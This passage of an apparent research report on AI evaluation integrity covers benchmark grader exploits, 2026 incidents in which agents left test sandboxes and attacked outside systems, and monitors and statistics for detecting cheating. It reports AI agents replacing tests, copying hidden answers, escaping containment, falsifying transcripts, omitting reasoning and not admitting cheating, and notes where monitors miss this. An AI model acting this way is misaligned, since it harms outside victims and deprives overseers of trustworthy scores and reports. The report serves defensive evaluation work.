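|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could replace the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| CVE-Bench | Evidence of an attack didn't prove that it had worked | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench | Test inputs varied too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose matching and an unreliable AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites had changed | 28 points too low |

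A do-nothing agent would have revealed little about most of these. It scores zero even on a benchmark whose tests an agent can replace, because replacing them takes a deliberate step. A low baseline therefore rules out only the crudest faults. But a do-nothing agent takes almost no effort to run on every task. A reviewer who reports only the average score may miss a few tasks that always pass.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, compares its design with the checklist. Pilot runs exposed shortcuts, which the researchers then closed. A separate agent does the scoring, using a standard evaluator and test data that the working agent can't reach. The researchers acknowledge one main gap, the lack of a human baseline.

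### Auditing benchmarks automatically

Going through a checklist by hand takes time, and new benchmarks appear every month. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, a paper mostly by UC Berkeley researchers, presents BenchJack, a tool that automates the work. BenchJack directs a coding agent to map the places where a model's output reaches the grader, search those places for known classes of flaw, and build a working exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under test. A flaw is confirmed if the exploit earns a high score without solving any tasks.

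The researchers derived eight classes of flaw from past incidents. They then ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks and identified the main flaws behind each successful exploit. Some benchmarks had two:

| Class of flaw | What it means | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could alter | 4 |
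| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs material that the agent supplied | 2 |
| Weak string matching | A loose comparison accepts wrong answers | 1 |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring skips a necessary check | 1 |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer can influence an AI judge | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that it doesn't need | 0 |

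BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so a review needs to cover the shared harness, where one flaw can affect every task, as well as the individual tasks.

BenchJack is a strong check on graders but a weak one on the sandbox boundary, because it searches for ways to raise a score. Unnecessary permissions seldom raise a score on their own, but they matter much more once an agent is trying to leave its sandbox. A containment reviewer therefore shouldn't be reassured by BenchJack's count of zero for excessive permissions.

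A second coding agent patched each benchmark, and the original exploits then failed almost completely. But running BenchJack again turned up new ones. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Reviewers who check a repair only by repeating the old exploit will therefore often approve a benchmark that can still be exploited.

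The researchers conclude that no patch can fix some design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. That seems right in general, but the distinction between patchable and unpatchable faults isn't sharp. SWE-bench Pro, one of the four benchmarks repaired successfully, had an isolation failure among its main flaws. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no more flaws, and the attacker and the repairer may miss the same ones because both ran on Claude Code. The audit measures what an agent could exploit, so it provides little evidence of how often models do so in practice.

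### The known cases against the checks

The next table shows how well the procedure would have worked on 14 cases with known outcomes. "Paper review" means listing the assumptions and channels, "inside test" means trying the routes from the sandbox, and "trivial agent" means an empty, constant or random submission. The last column covers running a reference solution. "Yes" means the check would probably have found the route, or the fault that led the agent to look for one.

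| Case | Paper review | Inside test | Trivial agent | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview exercise | Perhaps | Yes | No | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified history | No | Yes | No | No |
| KernelBench constant answers | No | No | Yes | No |
| CVE-Bench crashed servers | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| ROME's tunnel | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
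| Mythos 5 package | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| Anthropic's research model | Perhaps | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| First OpenAI message board | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second OpenAI message board | Perhaps | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| DseWiki posts | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No |
| AISI's July tests | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| Zero-days in the Hugging Face intrusion | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| **Probably caught** | **4** | **8** | **1** | **2** |

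For 11 of the 14 cases, at least one check would probably have caught the problem. Testing from inside would have caught the most, but it would have missed AISI's case because the connection was open on purpose. A paper review could have caught that case if the reviewers had asked whom the agents could contact and what anyone had told them about it. The trivial agent would have caught only one case, partly because most of the cases concern sandboxes rather than graders. None of the checks would reliably have found the zero-days.

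These numbers are almost certainly too high. Someone filling in the table already knows where each route was, while a reviewer before the run would have had to find it among many closed ones. The "yes" entries for the early Opus 4.6 and the research model depend on the tester trying other machines in the exercise, and the one for the second message board depends on the tester looking for new ways to write to the mirror after the repair. With a less thorough tester, inside tests would catch five cases instead of eight, and the whole procedure would catch eight of the 14. The four Anthropic cases involve the same vendor, so they count as fewer than four independent successes.

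The table also leaves out false alarms, since it includes only routes that turned out to matter. Its ranking of the checks is probably more reliable than its totals. Trying a route catches more than reading about it, for a reason that doesn't depend much on which cases are in the table.

### Who signs off

Under AISI's guidance, senior responsible owners (the officials accountable for the work) and technical leads decide case by case whether a failed test stops the run. Approval to run should also lapse whenever the model, the environment or the permitted services change. That rule would have made AISI reconsider open internet access sooner.

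AISI now says that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test the boundaries. That is a sensible standard for a sign-off, because the person signing only has to consider what would happen if the model misbehaved, without predicting whether it will.

Anthropic's practices apply to every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own interface, and the keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. Partners must verify this before every evaluation, confirm that the challenge is solvable and monitor the run live. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. It admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

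These requirements closely match the July failures, but they are less clear about who verifies the sandbox. If the vendor checks its own sandbox and Anthropic accepts its word, little will have changed. Anthropic could solve this by asking for the results of the negative tests, including the controls, and repeating a few of them itself.

OpenAI is relying more on automation. It is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, and it plans to move towards continuous red-teaming by agents. It is also adding automated probers, which check whether controls still work, and tripwires, which raise an alarm when an agent touches something it has no reason to touch. Continuous tests suit a large research system that changes every day, but someone still has to specify what should be impossible, and a test based on a wrong assumption will keep passing.

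Outside auditors may soon add another check. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe the voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. Stan's list names SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in xAI's place. The companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, so the auditors are due before the standards.

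The accord is a weak constraint. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". It is also unclear whether the auditors will examine test sandboxes or mainly the models. An auditor who wanted to examine a sandbox could start by asking for the record of the last negative test that failed and what the company did about it. If the company has no such record, either its sandbox is exceptionally good or it hasn't been testing the sandbox properly.

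Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, restrict the model's sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Whether these powers cover a test that goes wrong before release is disputed. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes an agent that escapes by accident and attacks real companies. The Commission has a better argument in the duty of providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from development. A developer would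 be unwise to rely on the exclusion until the question is settled. In any case, developers still need to review a test before running it, because a fine can encourage that review but comes only after the damage.

### Cost and delay

The main objection to searching for simple routes before a run is that it slows down work meant to make models safer. Evaluators often have little time between receiving a model and its release, and a week spent on the sandbox may leave less time for the tests.

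Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how much these checks can delay work. After the July incidents, it paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August. Earlier in the year, it had frozen all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned them to use only after repairs.

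Much of that was needed to catch up, because by spring Anthropic had been building environments faster than it could check them. People also had to judge each flag, and they sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. More checks won't help much if reviewers are too busy to take the results seriously. A smaller set of tests with clear results, such as whether a connection opens, requires less judgement from them.

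Skipping the review can cause greater losses than doing it. In late July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, along with models derived from it. Skipping a review for simple routes doesn't account for all of that loss, since the intrusion also needed zero-days, but a review might have prevented the message board.

The checks also vary greatly in how much time and computing power they need. A script can run a do-nothing agent and most of the negative tests before every evaluation. A HAZOP needs several experts to meet, and a long probe by the model uses a lot of computing power. AISI's Engineering Playbook, its 2026 guide to building evaluations, recommends matching containment to the risk of the work, and evaluators can use the same principle to decide how much review a test gets. Scripted checks make sense for every evaluation,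 while HAZOPs and long probes are easiest to justify for long runs, for models without their usual safeguards, and for tests that ask a model to attack something.

Restricting internet access by default further reduces the number of routes to check. CAISI looked at how its agents had used the internet, found that they mostly installed software, and decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline. Those evaluations have no outside connections to review, though someone still has to confirm from inside the sandbox that they are offline. In its cybersecurity evaluations, agents may install packages and reach a short list of approved sites. These evaluations need more attention, because each approved site may let agents do more than its name suggests.

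## Reading the records of a run and correcting its results

A review before a run can show that a route is open, but not whether a model will take it. It will also miss unknown vulnerabilities and faults that appear only during the run, such as a target that shuts down while the agent is still working. Evaluators have to read the run's records to find out what happened.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) describe two runs of the same task that earned the same reward. The agent had to work out which records in a telecoms dataset referred to the same entity. In one run, it wrote a program that worked this out from the data. In the other, it found the hidden answers in a public copy of the task and submitted groupings copied from them. Both runs used the same flawed task, so inspecting it could not have shown which run had copied the answers.

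### What the different records show

A review of a run naturally starts with the transcript, but the transcript may omit facts that decide whether the score is valid, such as what the grader received and how it arrived at the score. Zheng and colleagues tested how well detectors could tell runs that exploited a flaw from runs where the flaw was present but not exploited. A detector that used only transcripts was right 36% of the time, while their own system, which draws on records from the surrounding infrastructure, was right 96% of the time. Since they chose the runs used to test their own system, the gap may well be smaller elsewhere.

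Transcripts can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts from OpenAI's July incident and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them.

Network logs are harder to falsify if a machine outside the sandbox records them. They show where the agent's traffic went, even if the agent reported something different, but not why the agent sent it. Evaluators can also run hidden tests on a submission after the agent has finished, which may expose code that passes only the tests the agent could see.

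### How often models cheated in AISI's tests

In July 2026 AISI published a study of unprompted cheating by models in its capture-the-flag exercises. An automated monitor, itself a language model, read each run's reasoning and actions and labelled any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples that people had found.

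The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts and reports 67 of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. The other counts below are based on an assumed 475 runs per model, which fits the published percentages.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of 475 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
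| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

Chance could move each figure by two or three percentage points, so the table can distinguish the highest rates from the lowest but can't reliably rank models with similar rates. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of the model's training matter more. The monitor probably missed some cases, so all five rates are lower bounds.

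According to The Decoder, the GPT models mostly attacked systems outside the exercise and searched the internet, while the Claude models got around sandbox restrictions. A network log would show most of the searches, but it might miss an agent that gives itself more permissions without leaving its own machine.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Although some of this may be honest misunderstanding, since they often mentioned the action but thought the rules allowed it, a reviewer still can't rely on asking them.

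The models' written reasoning was also incomplete. Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes before each action, and it wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of its cases. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Even so, the reasoning is worth keeping. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of runs in which agents exploited flawed tasks, GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each run looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of the exploits from the full transcripts, but only 44% with the agents' reasoning and commentary removed. But reasoning can mislead, and Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It seems sensible to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to have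 a person read the runs where the two results differ.

AISI says that people review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes and that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in them. That is reassuring about the scores, but the reviewers and the monitor could have missed the same cheating.

### How CAISI searches its transcripts

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the tool it built instead. A reviewer model receives three things:

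- a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and an "other" category for anything new
- the transcript
- information about the task, including the original score and the intended solution

Three models review each transcript. Each model gives every suspected case a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can go straight to them. CAISI reported the cases where the models' average confidence was at least 5.

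According to *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI developed the rubric by first making the reviewers overzealous. For example, it asked them to flag every internet search. People then sorted the real cases from the false alarms and tightened the rules. This order makes sense because people can see a false alarm and correct it, but they may never learn about a kind of cheating that the reviewers don't flag. Transcripts on which the three models disagreed also helped by showing where the rubric was unclear.

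Giving the reviewers the intended solution made their reviews much more reliable. Puzzle designers hide flags in many odd places, so a legitimate solution can look like a shortcut to someone who doesn't know the answer. But the write-up that helps reviewers is also the file that evaluators most need to keep away from the model. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers could share such files only on request.

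The tool also showed why evaluators should count attempts and successes separately. On Cybench, CAISI found that all 14 models tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses worked, so the scores need no correction, but the guesses are still evidence of how the models behave.

### Three detectors on the same runs

In the EvilGenie experiment, Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting reward hacking: hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and language model judges. People reviewed every submission that any method flagged.

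Across the three commercial agents, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. On the clear problems, no submission with hard-coded answers passed all the hidden tests, so the hidden tests protected the score fairly well. They were less useful for studying conduct, because some agents hard-coded answers and still failed the visible tests.

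The check for edited files mostly caught Gemini deleting the test script after finishing. Its solutions were correct in those runs, and the researchers think it had learned in training to tidy up after itself.

The judges, which were given only the problem and the final code, did best. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no known errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm, while the much older GPT-3.5 missed four cases. On the ambiguous problems, where people could also reasonably disagree, every judge missed at least two cases. The 308 submissions included only 12 real cases, too few to rank the better judges.

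This seems to conflict with the 36% that Zheng and colleagues report for transcripts alone, probably because the tasks differ. A contest program is short, and hard-coded answers are visible in its code. In the telecoms task, the submission looked ordinary, and only the way the agent had obtained it was wrong. Gabor and colleagues also expect judging to be harder on large projects, and note that other researchers have had less success with it.

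A judge that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. METR measured a false alarm rate of 4.6% and a miss rate of 16.7% using GPT-5 runs on more complex tasks. If 100 of 10,000 runs involved cheating, a judge with those rates would catch about 83 of them and flag about 455 honest runs, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. People still have to check the flags before anyone changes a score.

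### Anthropic's search and AISI's alarm

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began to review 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward.

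Anthropic used AI agents for the search so that it could finish quickly. It did not notice until August, while assembling transcripts for METR, that the agents had missed the set containing the January incident. It then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found no further incidents as severe.

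The wider search was better mainly because it relied less on assumptions about which runs had been online. But a reviewer with a false alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 92,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, so a search like this needs a very strict threshold or further stages of review.

On the morning of July 28, ordinary network monitoring alerted AISI's security team to data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, a service that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code the agent had proposed to a public project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

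The alarm worked without anyone having to interpret the agent's reasoning, which is the main advantage of a network log. Detection was also partly luck. The activity had begun on July 25, and the monitoring was not designed to watch evaluations. It flagged the traffic because traffic of that kind looks suspicious on almost any network. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary web connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

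AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an action during the run. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It says its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents, but this is a fairly easy test because the monitors were built after those incidents. Anthropic uses a modified version of this monitoring during training, so that the model has less incentive to learn to evade the monitor.

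### How many runs to read

Evaluators often run a small pilot or read a random sample of transcripts, and both can easily miss a rare problem. At AISI's July rate of 10 out-of-scope runs in 122, or about 8.2%, the probability that a pilot of 20 independent runs would include no out-of-scope runs is (1 − 0.082)²⁰, or about 18%.

Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Reading transcripts at random is close to useless for finding something this rare. A reviewer who read 1,000 would find at least one of the six only about 4% of the time, and would have to read about 55,000, well over a third of the total, for a 95% chance.

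Real runs aren't independent, which makes small samples even less reliable. In AISI's tests, how often runs went out of scope depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs, and at that rate a 20-run pilot would have about a 1% chance of showing no out-of-scope runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs, which raises that chance to about 56%. A pilot with any of the other five models might have shown none.

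Runs can also affect each other. AISI's later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and OpenAI's agents shared a message board. Repeated runs of one exercise also share its faults, which is why four of Anthropic's six affected runs attacked the same company. In an extreme case, the 20 runs in a pilot might fall into five groups of four, with the runs in each group always behaving alike. The pilot would then provide only as much information as five independent runs, and its chance of missing AISI's problem would rise from 18% to about 65%.

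The same clustering helps once somebody has found a case, because the other runs of that exercise, with that model or on that service, are the obvious places to look next. Before then, a reviewer can search for signs that a bypass would leave. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest several kinds of transcript to read first:

- successful runs with suspiciously few steps
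- runs that hit tool errors or came close to a limit
- tasks where repeated attempts got very different scores
- cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones

If Anthropic's first filtering stage kept every affected run, a transcript from the 2% it flagged was about 52 times as likely to contain an incident as one picked at random.

A targeted search finds only what its designers thought to look for. Dubois and colleagues tried to find refusals in a security test by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in too many ways for this to work. It is therefore worth reading a small random sample as well. The sample will rarely include a one-in-20,000 event, but it may reveal a common problem that nobody thought to search for.

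### Stopping, searching and notifying

How urgently evaluators should stop a run depends on what the agent can reach. If it has only found a leaked answer, they can let the run finish and correct the score later. If it can reach other people's systems, they should stop the run before investigating. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, before it had identified any incidents. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym after the July 19 alert, although it had let an earlier run continue after a warning in June.

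Responders should save evidence before they clean up. OpenAI had preserved files from an outside account that its agents used for storage, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigators had also come across the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. From these matches, the companies could be fairly sure they were investigating the same incident.

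The next step is to search older runs for the same route. OpenAI has reviewed millions of training and evaluation runs, and AISI is auditing its past evaluations. Outsiders can help if evaluators publish their transcripts. CAISI notes that SWE-bench's public records let others check how much the history leak had affected its leaderboard.

Those affected may not know anything happened. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on July 27 but could not reach one of them at first. AISI told GitHub before publishing, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted. Other evaluators who use the same vendor or benchmark also need to know, since their setups may have the same fault.

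### Correcting the score

When cheating is rare, CAISI suggests finding the affected runs afterwards and discarding them. When it is common, evaluators can add a judge to the scoring system that automatically fails any run that breaks the rules. The choice can matter enormously, as METR found when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon:

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
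|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure tends to give too low an estimate, because it assumes, often wrongly, that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. For instance, Opus 4.8 still solved most of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro when Cursor removed the answers. Counting cheating as success tends to give too high an estimate, because it assumes that the model could have done the task honestly.

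Discarding the runs works only if cheating is spread evenly across tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was not, and discarding those runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a highly capable model. Both this method and counting cheating as failure also depend on detection, because METR scores any successful cheating it misses as an honest success.

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. A fixed rule stops evaluators from picking the number they prefer after seeing the results. Publishing all three estimates is even better. If they are close together, the choice between them hardly matters, but here the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. A developer deciding what safeguards a model needs should probably give more weight to the higher estimates, since underestimating a model is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

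Only a new run with the route closed, not rescoring, can show what the model would have done without the shortcut. A new run takes time and may expose another route. METR instead used benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research work. This judgement is reasonable but weaker than a measurement, and it relies partly on the developer's own figures.

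### From detection to disclosure

All three organisations published within about a week of finding their main incidents:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (first three incidents) | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity began | July 8 | April | July 25 |
| Detected | July 19 | July 24 | July 28 |
| Disclosed | July 21 | July 30 | August 4 |
| Start to detection | 11 days | About three months | 3 days |
| Detection to disclosure | 2 days | 6 days | 7 days |

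OpenAI was the fastest to disclose, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on July 16, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet for long. OpenAI's figure would also be 24 days instead of two if counted from the June alert. Anthropic had no such pressure, since the victims it reached hadn't noticed anything. The table omits Anthropic's fourth incident, from January, which the company didn't publish until September.

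The delays before detection varied far more than the delays after it, and they matter more to the victims, who can't replace a stolen password until they know about the theft. An evaluator with limited time would probably do more good by checking its logs daily than by cutting the delay before disclosure from six days to three.

Publishing quickly can also lead to mistakes. Anthropic says its wish to disclose the incidents promptly limited both its first search and its early analysis of what Claude believed, and it later had to correct both. It had said in July that the account was preliminary. But speed also helped considerably, because OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start the review that uncovered the open connections at Irregular.
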